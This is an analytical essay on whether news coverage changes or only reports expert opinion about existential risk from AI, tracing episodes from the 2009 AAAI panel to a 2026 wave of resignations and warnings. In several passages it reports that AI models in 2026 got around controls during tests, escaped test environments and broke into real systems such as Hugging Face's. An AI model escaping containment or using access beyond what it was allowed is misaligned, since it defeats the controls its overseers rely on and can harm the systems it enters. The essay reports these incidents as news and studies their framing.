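# Does Press Coverage Shape Expert Opinion on AI Risk or Only Report It?

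## What it means for coverage to shape or report expert opinion

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the risk that advanced AI systems cause human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. News outlets have covered it in waves for more than a decade, relying heavily on experts. People disagree about how this coverage affects those experts. It may change what researchers believe, say or work on, or it may only report views they already held. Alternatively, the press and researchers may both be reacting to the same AI systems.

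The disagreement intensified in September 2026, when a 27-year-old researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic. Coxon wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected replies from inside the industry. Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on alignment (getting an AI system's aims to match what people want), agreed with Coxon and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. Drake Thomas, also of Anthropic, assured readers that the staff were simply scared. Two weeks later, the technology journalist Karl Bode disagreed in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (2026), arguing that the industry had talked the press into a doomsday scare with no evidence behind it. Bode wrote that such talk makes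 software look more capable than it is, makes protectionist laws easier to pass and distances executives from their own bad choices.

Coxon and Bode agree that the story went from the companies to the newsrooms, but they disagree about whether the speakers meant it. Neither claims that a newspaper changed a researcher's mind. Testing that claim requires specifying which experts are meant and what kind of change would count.

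### Who counts as an expert

AI researchers are people who publish on or build AI systems, whatever their specialty. AI safety researchers are the subset who work on preventing harm from advanced systems. Both groups include company staff. Coxon spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, so he is an AI researcher but not a safety researcher. Hubinger is a safety researcher who works for a company. Alex Turner, who also backed Coxon, did safety research at Google DeepMind until he left in June 2026.

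Critics dispute the credentials as much as the claims. Bode stressed that Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months. The science writer Philip Ball (2026) argued in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on it. An older complaint concerns outsiders. Galanos (2019), in *Exploring expanding expertise*, traced how scientists, intellectuals and entrepreneurs who were eminent in their own fields, but whose knowledge of AI was open to doubt, came to present AI as an existential threat between 2014 and 2018.

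These boundaries affect the answer. If reporters quote physicists one year and AI company staff ten years later, "expert opinion" in the press will shift even if no physicist or engineer has changed their mind.

### Four things coverage might change

An expert's private belief, which an anonymous survey might record, can differ from the public statements they make under their own name. Coxon claimed that executives and senior researchers soften their words for the press and sound more frightened in private, while Bode's account implies that executives exaggerate. If Coxon is right, one resignation could lead to a sudden increase in alarmed statements by making it easier for others to speak, even if private belief hasn't changed.

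Beliefs about the media can also change what people say. *The Influence of Presumed Media Influence in Politics* argues that much of what politicians do follows from their belief that the media are powerful, which makes them want to appear in the news. Similarly, a researcher who expects a frightened public to push governments into acting might speak out more after a wave of coverage without changing their estimate of the danger.

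Coverage might also affect the topics researchers work on. A researcher could move from image recognition to alignment because grants and students have moved there, and still give the same odds of catastrophe. Coverage might affect who enters the field too, which can shift the average opinion without changing anyone's mind.

Press coverage can change a field's average opinion without changing anyone's mind, by causing people to join or leave. This is a composition effect. Suppose 300 of a field's 1,000 researchers, or 30%, worry about existential risk. If a run of alarming stories draws in 200 newcomers, 150 of them worried, the field then has 1,200 members, 450 of them worried, and the worried share rises to 37.5%. In general, if newcomers make up a fraction *f* of the enlarged field, and the worried share is *p* among the old members and *q* among the new, the overall share rises by *f*(*q*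 − *p*). Here that is one sixth of 45 percentage points, or 7.5 points. Departures can also raise the share. If nobody joined and 100 of the original 700 unworried researchers quit in irritation, it would rise to 33.3%.

Persuasion could produce the same 37.5% by converting 75 of the original 1,000. Two surveys that each draw a fresh sample cannot distinguish this from the effect of newcomers. A survey that returns to the same people would show 30% both times if newcomers caused the change, and a rise to 37.5% if persuasion did. Coverage did have an effect in the newcomers example, because it changed the opinion of the field without changing the opinion of any existing member. Whether "the press changed expert opinion" is true therefore depends on whether "expert opinion" refers to the field as a whole or to its existing members.

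### Which way the influence runs

If researchers were more worried after a wave of stories than before it, the coverage might have made them so. A researcher who had never thought hard about extinction might read about a respected colleague's fears and decide the risk is higher. But experts' worry might equally have prompted the coverage. Anna Wang, who worked at Google DeepMind before Anthropic, described Coxon's fear as common among her peers. If she is right, reporters in September were describing an opinion that already existed.

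Coverage and expert opinion can have a common cause, an event that affects each of them independently. Hall reports in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that Coxon told *Wired* that incidents such as July's breach at the AI start-up Hugging Face had helped spur him to speak. In that breach, OpenAI models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet during a test, then compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. The breach also made news in its own right. Someone who looked only at headlines and researchers' statements would see them rise together and might conclude that one caused the other.

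It is also possible that expert opinion stayed the same and only the reporters' choice of sources changed. In a field where 300 of 1,000 researchers are worried, a journalist could spend a year quoting only worried researchers, or only unworried ones, and quote them all accurately.

| Account | What the timing should look like | Who should change |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage moves experts | Opinion shifts after heavy coverage, even when there is no technical news behind it | Researchers who follow the press most closely, or appear in it |
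| Experts move coverage | Private opinion shifts first, or was there all along, and the stories follow | Nobody, as a result of the stories |
| A common cause moves both | Both shift after the event, in either order | Researchers who know most about the event, whatever they read |
| Journalists select one part of expert opinion | Quoted opinion shifts while the field's opinion stays put | Nobody; only the names in the articles change |

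Real cases will be messier than the table. People adjust to coverage they expect as well as coverage they have seen, so an article can have an effect before it is published. Entry into the field is slow, so someone who reads a frightening magazine feature at eighteen may not publish on AI for another eight or ten years. Coverage and expert opinion may also influence each other. The writer Mark O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us*, holds that apocalyptic ideas feed a "viciously recursive" cycle of hype. In a cycle like that, which came first depends on the starting point one chooses.

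### Concepts from communication research

Media effects researchers have mostly studied ordinary citizens. Van Aelst (2014), in *Media, Political Agendas and Public Policy*, notes that they have paid far less attention to politicians, who are both subjects and sources of the news. AI researchers are in a similar position. In *Reciprocal Effects*, Kepplinger uses the title phrase for the media's impact on the people they report about, and proposes a feedback model of this impact for decision makers in politics and business. Most of the other useful concepts were first developed to describe the general audience, and some apply poorly to experts.

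Agenda-setting is the media's influence on which issues people think are important, as distinct from what they conclude about them. In the classic study, *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), McCombs and Shaw compared the issues that voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, thought important with the issues emphasized in the news they received. During the 1968 presidential campaign, interviewers asked 100 voters who had not firmly decided how to vote what the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. The researchers also coded the political content of the nine newspapers, magazines and news broadcasts that supplied nearly all of the town's political news. The media's emphasis on the main issues correlated with voters' emphasis at 0.967 for prominent news items and 0.979 for minor ones.

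Those correlations are strikingly high, but they compare voters as a group with the media as a group, and McCombs and Shaw concede that they do not prove influence. They doubted that voters and editors were simply responding to the same events, because voters could follow a national campaign only through the media. Few people take part in a campaign, and fewer still meet a candidate. AI researchers, however, build the models, read the papers and run the tests themselves, so the same correlation among them would be much weaker evidence that the press had influenced them.

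Still, agenda-setting could affect an expert in a way that many surveys would miss. A researcher might put the chance of extinction at 5% both before and after a wave of stories, yet come to regard extinction risk as the field's most important problem.

Framing is how a story presents an issue once it is on the agenda. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) drew together scattered uses of the word and defined it as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more salient, so as to promote a particular definition of the problem, its cause, a moral judgment or a remedy. His best-known illustration comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. The safe option was chosen by 72% of people when it was described as saving 200 lives, but by 22% when it was described as leaving 400 people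 to die.

The summer's break-ins by AI models have been framed in two competing ways. Hall writes that to Coxon and Hubinger they look like the first signs of a possible catastrophe. Artem Dinaburg, a researcher at the cybersecurity company Trail of Bits, calls them security incidents, which suggests that the remedy is better security practice. But Entman warns that finding a frame in a text does not show that readers adopted it, since that depends on the ideas they already hold. He expects framing to affect most people strongly because they are not well informed about most issues. Experts reading about their own subject should therefore be harder to sway, though this is an inference from Entman's argument that he did not test.

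Source selection is journalists' choice of which experts to quote. It overlaps with framing, because Entman counts a text's sources among the things that convey its frame. Quoting only alignment researchers, for example, largely determines what kind of problem a story is about. Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* reviews research suggesting that AI reporting tends to follow industry sources.

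Medialization occurs when scientists adjust their behaviour to the demands and rewards of media attention. In *Science and the media*, the German sociologist Peter Weingart (1998) described science and the media as ever more closely coupled and gave three examples: scientists releasing results to the press before formal publication, media prominence becoming entangled with scientific reputation, and researchers starting talk of catastrophe to catch the public's attention, which he called the "cassandra syndrome". Critics now allege something similar about AI, but they are writing about companies, while Weingart was writing about science's growing dependence on public support.

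Lehmkuhl, Promies and Leidecker-Sandmann (2023), in *Repercussions of media coverage on science?*, divide the idea that coverage changes science into two premises: that science has come to matter more to the public and the media, and that public attention has come to matter more to science as competition for resources grows. They find the idea plausible in individual cases but think empirical research cannot refute it. A scientist who exaggerates a finding may be trying to impress journalists or colleagues, and the exaggeration looks the same either way. It is also impossible to observe how a science would have developed without mass media. They doubt that journalism has much influence on science, because newsrooms seldom cover the same study or the same scientist. They consider such influence more likely when newsrooms do, and in September 2026 a great many of them covered Coxon.

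### Who holds which view

Most of the people who regard the coverage as an accurate report appear in it themselves. Coxon, Hubinger, Wang, Thomas and Turner all say that the fear is real and that many of their colleagues share it. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported support from more senior figures and quoted the safety researcher Paul Christiano as now seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

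Other writers instead trace the story to the industry's interests. The technology critic Paris Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argues that tales of rogue AI generate press and impress investors. O'Connell likewise ties apocalyptic talk to the sector's need for capital. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objects to the story's effect on the agenda, because it draws attention away from issues such as data centres and AI weapons. Ball returned to the subject in October with *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, which argues that technology companies have spread the myth of their own genius so successfully that they now seem to believe it. If so, the fear could be both sincere and a product of publicity.

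Other critics put more of the blame on newsrooms. Nielsen finds that reporters often take claims about AI at face value. Ball quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who objects to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle", a complaint about who is treated as an authority.

Much of this argument is older than the systems that set it off in 2026. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni complained about news coverage of long-term AI risk and blamed the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* drew on surveys of AI researchers. Etzioni then ran his own survey and concluded that the results refuted Bostrom. *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a reply published in MIT Technology Review, argued that Etzioni had not addressed the reason for the book's impact.

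## Press features on AI risk and how experts answered them, 2009 to 2023

Etzioni's survey came in the middle of a long exchange between journalists and AI researchers. Several times between 2009 and 2023, researchers responded to an alarming story or a celebrity's warning, usually with a report, an open letter or a poll, and the response often became news itself. Comparing what researchers had said before each wave of coverage with what they did afterward gives some idea of who influenced whom.

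### The AAAI panel

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, commissioned a panel on the long-term future of AI. He was then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional society. AAAI cited media discussion of AI, and anxiety about it among both scientists and the public, as reasons for the study. Horvitz told a reporter that "sooner or later we would have to make some sort of statement" because people were so concerned about the rise of intelligent machines.

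AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Etzioni. They conferred by email and phone for several months, then met in California in February 2009. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported overall scepticism about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, and about any large-scale loss of control. One subgroup proposed telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were. But Khatchadourian (2015) later reported in *The Doomsday Invention* that the subgroup's head, David McAllester, thought it would be hubris to claim 99% certainty that people were safe for fifty years.

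The panel's members told their colleagues about the study before they told the public. The programme of IJCAI (2009), an international AI conference, lists a session on it on 15 July, ten days before The New York Times published John Markoff's *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009). Markoff began with scientists "impressed and alarmed" by advances in AI. Further down, he wrote that they generally discounted superintelligence and had focused on criminals, autonomous weapons and jobs. Fortnow (2009), a computer scientist who knew several of the panelists, compared the article to bad science fiction in a blog post, *The Singularity*. He also reported McAllester's view that machines would definitely outthink humans eventually, and disagreed with it.

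Public alarm clearly affected what these researchers discussed, which is a kind of agenda-setting. Not all of that alarm came from the news. Horvitz and Selman mentioned a book and a forthcoming film, both called *The Singularity Is Near*. The alarm seems to have made public statements more reassuring, but there is little sign that it affected the panel's conclusions. The clearest change of mind came from the meeting. Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University told the Times that he went in very optimistic and left wanting to be more outspoken, particularly about the collection of personal data.

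### The warnings of 2014

The Independent's *Stephen Hawking*, published in spring 2014, was an alarming opinion piece written by the physicists Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and by Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook. They used the Johnny Depp film *Transcendence* as their news peg and argued that hardly anyone outside four non-profit institutes was doing serious research on the long-term risks of AI. Hawking, Tegmark and Russell were already on the advisory board of one of those institutes, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (University of Cambridge, 2014). The newspaper was publishing a view that the four scientists had held for some time.

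The bigger headlines went to people outside the field. *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'* (Kedmey, 2014) reported remarks that Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, made at MIT in October. In December, Hawking told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". He was answering a question about the new software he used to communicate, according to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*.

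Two days after the interview, *Is Stephen Hawking right?* (Dowe, 2014) credited Hawking with reviving the debate. Etzioni objected that the popular dystopian vision "equates intelligence with autonomy". *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) quoted his objection and stressed that Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates were not AI researchers. A Popular Science piece claimed that genuine AI researchers were not worried, and *AI Researchers On AI Risk* answered it by collecting statements from researchers who were. Markoff (2015) switched sides, in a sense, with *Relax, the Terminator Is Far Away*, which contrasted the fears of Musk, Hawking and Gates with how slow and clumsy real robots were.

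By mid-2015, much of the argument was about who counted as an expert and what the experts thought. Press coverage had led researchers to speak publicly about a subject that many of them considered remote, and they mostly restated opinions they already held.

### An open letter and its headlines

On 2 January 2015 about 70 researchers met in San Juan, Puerto Rico, for a conference on AI safety. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark had co-founded, hosted the conference and invited no reporters. Afterwards it published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". The letter's strongest warnings were two mild sentences, one of which mentioned "potential pitfalls".

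Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) is a furious account of how the press covered the letter. CNET and the BBC presented it as a call to protect humanity from machines and rein in research, and neither story quoted anyone who had worked on it. Bart Selman, the Cornell computer scientist who had co-chaired the AAAI panel and contributed to the letter, told the magazine that its purpose was to calm the hysteria in the press while raising nearer-term problems, and that a takeover by AI was "not that big of a worry for us". Viktoriya Krakovna, one of the institute's founders, was alarmed that reporters had focused almost entirely on superintelligence. If Selman was right about its purpose, the letter led to more of the kind of coverage it was meant to correct.

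Musk then announced $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, which the institute would distribute as grants. The magazine had to correct itself, and the columnist admitted underplaying the institute's interest in superintelligence. The text was bland enough for people with quite different fears to sign, so a reporter who wanted to know what the signatories believed would have had to ask each of them.

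In *Intelligence Explosion*, the slides for a talk, Selman recalled that the 2009 AAAI panel had seen no great urgency and had found outsiders' warnings alarmist. Five years later, sentiment had changed among "a good fraction" of AI researchers, mainly, he said, because machine perception had finally started to work. For more than fifty years, researchers had built planning and reasoning methods on the assumption that something else would supply the machine's sight and hearing. Deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, was now supplying both, so the older methods could be put to use.

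Selman does not include press coverage among his reasons. Russell similarly told Khatchadourian that nearly all his contemporaries were seeing progress they had not expected. These accounts suggest that press coverage and expert opinion had a common cause, but they are impressions rather than counts, and scientists may be slow to notice, or to admit, that a newspaper influenced them.

### The New Yorker on Nick Bostrom

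Khatchadourian's long profile of Bostrom appeared in The New Yorker in November 2015, the year after *Superintelligence* became a bestseller. It contained plenty of doom but also reported the field's scepticism. Khatchadourian wrote that people who say AI is not a problem "tend to work in artificial intelligence". Edward Feigenbaum, an emeritus professor at Stanford, called it ridiculous to discuss such things so early. Jaron Lanier of Microsoft thought the argument was really about religion. Etzioni conceded that the field would one day have to face deep philosophical questions, but wanted to see evidence first.

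Khatchadourian also found what he called a respected minority who had begun to wonder. Twenty-five years earlier, Mitchell had felt that there were gaping holes in the field's knowledge, but he no longer did. Richard Sutton, a highly cited Canadian computer scientist, gave a 25% chance that AI would arrive by 2030 and a 10% chance that it never would. Geoffrey Hinton, a central figure in deep learning, expected it no sooner than 2070. But when Khatchadourian asked whether people could control such a system, Hinton replied that less intelligent things had no good track record of controlling more intelligent ones.

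A reader of Khatchadourian's whole article would have got a fair idea of the range of opinion in 2015, which counts against the claim that the press simply buried the sceptics. Khatchadourian himself complained that both sides had appeared in caricature because they had argued on blogs and in the popular press rather than in peer-reviewed journals.

### Two surveys and two headlines

Researchers made two more attempts to correct the popular picture in September 2016. The first came from Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, traced the project back to the AAAI panel. The project's first report rejected the more fantastic predictions in the popular press and found no reason to regard AI as an imminent threat to humanity. Five of the people who wrote it, including Etzioni and the chair,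 Peter Stone, had served on the AAAI panel, which had suggested such outreach seven years earlier.

Etzioni's own article, *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*, followed on 20 September. Etzioni began with frightening headlines from The Guardian and Newsweek, then criticized Bostrom's evidence on when human-level AI would arrive. That evidence combined surveys of four groups, including the participants in a conference in Thessaloniki and the members of the Greek AI association. Etzioni complained that Bostrom gave neither the response rates nor the wording of the questions.

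Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, supply both. Their questionnaire differed from Etzioni's in several ways, including what it asked.

| | Müller and Bostrom | Etzioni |
|---|---|---|
| Date | November 2012 to May 2013 | March 2016 |
| People asked | About 550 in four groups, including the 100 most cited AI authors | 193 AAAI fellows, whom the society honours for sustained contributions |
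| Replies | 170 (31%), of which 29 came from the 100 most cited | 80 (41%) |
| Question on timing | By what year will it be 10%, 50% and 90% likely that machines can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human? | When will we achieve superintelligence, "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field"? |
| Answers on timing | Among the most cited authors, the median year for a 50% chance was 2050 | Next 10 years, 0%; 10 to 25 years, 7.5%; more than 25 years, 67.5%; never, 25% |
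| Question on harm | How likely is each of five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to existential catastrophe? | None |

AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* confirms that Etzioni's poll consisted of a single question. Etzioni added the 67.5% who chose "more than 25 years" to the 25% who chose "never" and concluded that 92.5% of respondents placed superintelligence "beyond the foreseeable horizon". The magazine presented this as evidence that few experts saw a threat.

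Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Russell published their reply in MIT Technology Review. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in the survey, so Etzioni had in effect counted him as unworried, although he was one of the people in the field best known for worrying about AI. Dafoe and Russell argued that the date people expect superintelligence to arrive does not show how dangerous it would be. By Etzioni's reasoning, people could ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change because most of the damage is decades away. Bostrom's case also did not depend on superintelligence coming soon, and he thought the experts in his surveys put too little probability on late dates. Two risk researchers had made much the same point in *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (World Economic Forum, 2014). They expected human-level AI later than AI scientists tended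 to, but thought the safety research would also take decades.

Dafoe and Russell also showed that the two surveys agreed. If half of the most cited authors put the 50% date for roughly human-level machines at 2050 or later, one would expect most AAAI fellows to put superintelligence more than 25 years away. Etzioni could equally have reported that 75% of experts thought superintelligence was coming.

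They were right on the main point, because a survey that never mentions harm cannot show that experts see no threat. But their own evidence was weaker than they made it sound. They cited a finding that more than half of the most cited authors gave at least a 15% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. Only 29 of those authors had replied, so "more than half" could mean as few as 15 people. The survey invitation also carried Müller's and Bostrom's names and mentioned Bostrom's forthcoming book, and this may have attracted people who already took the subject seriously.

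Etzioni's suspicion about the mix of respondents was also partly justified. Müller and Bostrom's summary puts the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at about one in three. But 115 of the 170 replies came from people who had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted. The two groups of attendees gave existential catastrophe average probabilities of 18% and 24%, while the Greek association gave 6% and the most cited authors 8%. These last two groups, which were more technical, put the chance of any bad outcome at about one in five. All of these figures assume that machines able to do most human jobs will exist at some point. Even so, an average of 8% for existential catastrophe does not support the headline's "No".

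Etzioni responded on 2 November. He apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and he agreed with Dafoe and Russell that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He still thought that statements about AI risk should rest on data, and said many differences remained. By 2019 AI Impacts was citing his article under a softer headline, *Most Experts Say AI Isn't as Much of a Threat as You Might Think*, although the survey had not asked that either. *New article from Oren Etzioni* summarises a list he later published of warning signs of dangerous AI, which includes fully self-driving cars and AI doctors.

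Both sides blamed the media for the confusion, though both had argued their case in a magazine. Anyone who saw only the two headlines would have thought that two polls of experts had reached opposite results. Press coverage changed what Etzioni did, since he responded to it by surveying his colleagues, but nobody in the exchange reported changing their estimate of the risk.

### Spring 2023

The warnings of 2023 came from people closer to the centre of the field. On 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking laboratories to pause the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Musk, Russell and the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio signed it. A week later Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about the danger for two decades, argued in TIME that a pause was far too little. He wanted governments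 to shut down advanced AI development worldwide and to be willing to bomb data centres that broke the rules.

Other experts replied almost at once, as they had in 2014. Researchers who had written *Stochastic Parrots*, a well-known critique of language models, objected that the pause letter dwelt on hypothetical dangers while neglecting harms already happening. In early April, 19 current and former leaders of AAAI published their own letter about problems such as error, bias and misuse. They included Horvitz, who had commissioned the reassuring panel of 2008.

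On 1 May The New York Times reported that Hinton had left Google so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI. He had not signed the pause letter because he did not want to criticise companies in public before leaving his job. He also said that he now expected AI to overtake people much sooner than he had thought. Khatchadourian had recorded Hinton's doubts about controlling AI eight years earlier, so the news in May reflected a change in his view of the timing and in what he felt free to say.

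On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The centre said that people found it hard to voice such concerns, and that it wanted experts to know how many others shared them. The statement needed publicity to achieve that aim, and it could have made experts more willing to speak about their fears without making them more afraid.

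TIME's cover that June read "THE END OF HUMANITY", with the letters A and I highlighted. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, by a critic of AI-risk campaigners, describes the commercial incentive to publish such stories. A Guardian journalist reported that his piece on worst-case scenarios had drawn five times as many readers as his piece on best-case ones, and a Financial Times essay warning of "God-like AI" was the site's most-read story the day it appeared. These readership figures help explain the volume of coverage, but they don't show whether Hinton or Bengio meant what they said.

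### From a book to a research grant

Coverage could also influence a field through funding. A book attracts attention, a rich reader takes up its cause and funds research, and the grants draw people into the subject. The obvious example is Bostrom's book, Musk's donation and the Future of Life Institute's grants.

Some of the links are documented. Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* records that Musk recommended *Superintelligence* on Twitter in 2014 and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?* connected his MIT warning with his recent reading. Musk pledged $10 million the following January. Khatchadourian reports that researchers applied for the money instead of mocking Musk, and that Bostrom's institute helped to evaluate the proposals and received $1.5 million. That summer the Future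 of Life Institute announced its first awards, about $7 million for 37 projects.

The link to the press is the weakest part of the chain. Musk was already talking about the dangers of AI on CNBC in June 2014, according to The Conversation, and the book came out in July, so the book probably strengthened a worry he already had. There is no evidence that a news story led Musk to the book or to the donation, and most of the coverage quoted him. Headlines may have helped by making the subject respectable and easier to fund, but that is a guess.

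It is also uncertain whether grants drew new researchers into AI safety. A computer scientist who won a grant in 2015 might have moved into safety because of it, or might have just relabeled existing work. To find out which, someone would need to compare winners' publications before and after the grant with those of applicants who narrowly missed out.

Ideas about AI risk also spread outside the press. Freethink quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, claiming in 2024 that its ideas had heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. He mentioned forum posts, conference talks and a workshop that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, attended in 2015. Habryka has an obvious interest in the claim, but if it is even partly true, some of the most influential people in AI met these ideas directly rather than through press coverage.

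### What case histories cannot show

These episodes are on record because someone commented publicly. They leave out any graduate student who read the New Yorker profile and quietly switched to safety research, as well as the many readers who were unmoved by it. The people who do appear had strong views and access to editors, so they are a poor sample of the field.

Timing also does little to separate the effect of press coverage from that of technical progress. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio of MIT predicted that machines would need at least another twenty years of basic research before they could describe the content of an image. A month later Google announced a system that wrote captions for photographs, and Hawking gave his BBC interview a few weeks after that. A researcher who felt more worried in January 2015 could have been reacting to the captioning system, the interview or both.

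Some worry clearly came before the coverage. Müller and Bostrom collected their answers before the 2014 wave, and they cite a much older poll that the AI researcher Donald Michie published in 1973. Of the British and American computer scientists who answered a question about machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half called the risk negligible, and most of the rest called it substantial. But these polls used different questions and different respondents, so they cannot show whether anyone changed their mind. Müller and Bostrom thought it might be worth repeating theirs. If they had surveyed the same 29 highly cited authors again in 2015, they could have seen whether those individuals had become more worried, but they would still have needed to find out whether the reason was Hawking or the captions.

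## The order of events in the 2026 wave of coverage

The records for 2026 are much better than those for 2014. Many of the people involved posted on X, which timestamps every message, so for several statements we can check which news stories had already been published when the expert spoke.

| Date (2026) | Event | Where it first became public |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI discloses that its models broke into Hugging Face's systems | Company announcement |
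| 28 July | More than 1,100 AI company employees publish a joint statement | The statement's own website |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra | Company announcement |
| 6 September | OpenAI's chief scientist warns against racing ahead | Company blog |
| 8 September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic | X |
| 9 September | Evan Hubinger and other staff agree with Coxon | X |
| 9 September | Paul Christiano estimates a 15% risk over three years | His own newsletter |
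| September | Dario Amodei calls on the industry to slow down | His own essay |
| 29 September | Neel Nanda gives at least a 10% chance of extinction | A non-profit's videos, shared first with Reuters |
| 16 November | Christiano speaks of roughly 10% over the next year | Podcast |
| 24 November | Unnamed employees say they fear unreleased models | News report |

Only the last of these stories began with a reporter. In the other cases an expert, a company or a campaign spoke first and the press followed, although coverage in earlier months could have influenced anyone on the list.

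### The break-ins and the July statement

Over the summer OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems without permission. OpenAI's announcement concerned the breach at Hugging Face. Both companies paused some evaluations while they added safeguards, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

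Some outlets later misdated that breach. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, published in September, put it in the previous month, and SecureWorld's *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Exposes a Real AI Containment Gap* put it in late August. But Nolan (2026) had already described it on 29 July in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Anyone relying on the August date would conclude that company staff issued their joint warning before the breach, when they issued it shortly afterwards.

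The signatories of that warning, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They said competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and the statement does not mention extinction.

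The website lists 1,171 employees, while Nolan counted more than 1,200 the day after publication. Neither figure shows what share of the companies' staff agreed, since there is no record of who declined to sign. Many of the best-known signatories are executives, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, four of his co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

Some signatories went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was in a "deadly race" and would have to coordinate to survive. Matthew Rahtz, who now works at Google after three years evaluating what AI systems can do, called the recent pace of progress a shock. John Schulman, chief scientist at the start-up Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. The organisers of the 2023 extinction statement had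 a similar aim.

Nolan's sober report on the statement described the wording as careful and slightly vague, and quoted Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories and said they did not want a pause. Nolan linked the statement to the Hugging Face breach, which had alarmed people inside and outside the companies. The breach may have persuaded people to sign, but Anthropic had already supplied the central idea. Its research, published in June, said that its models wrote most of the code added to its codebase and that the world lacked the tools to pace such acceleration deliberately. The July statement used nearly the same words.

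### The night of 8 September

OpenAI made several major announcements in the days before Coxon resigned. It released GPT-6 Astra on Thursday 3 September, and its leaders began to talk openly about artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as AI that can outperform humans at most economically valuable work. On Sunday it announced that it had built an "automated research intern". The same day its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. On Tuesday OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics. Coxon announced his resignation that evening.

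Zeteo reproduced Coxon's posts and the replies with their timestamps. Coxon posted his line about AI killing everyone by the end of the decade at 00:04 UTC on 9 September, which was Tuesday evening in the United States. Sixteen minutes later, the technology journalist Casey Newton published an article on the same theme, *The AI warnings are coming from inside the lab* (2026). The article takes ten minutes to read and is about OpenAI, so it was almost certainly not a response to Coxon, and reporters were already covering warnings from insiders before he became famous.

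Hubinger's reply, with its estimate of more than 10% within a decade, went up at 01:27, 83 minutes after the post it quoted. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI followed at 04:42. One early press report, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), appeared at 07:33 and quoted both Coxon and Hubinger. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) followed at 11:24. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) appeared at 14:35, when the story had been on X for more than fourteen hours. Not all of the press was this slow, as *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026), a newsletter written the next day, credits The Wall Street Journal with a story within hours.

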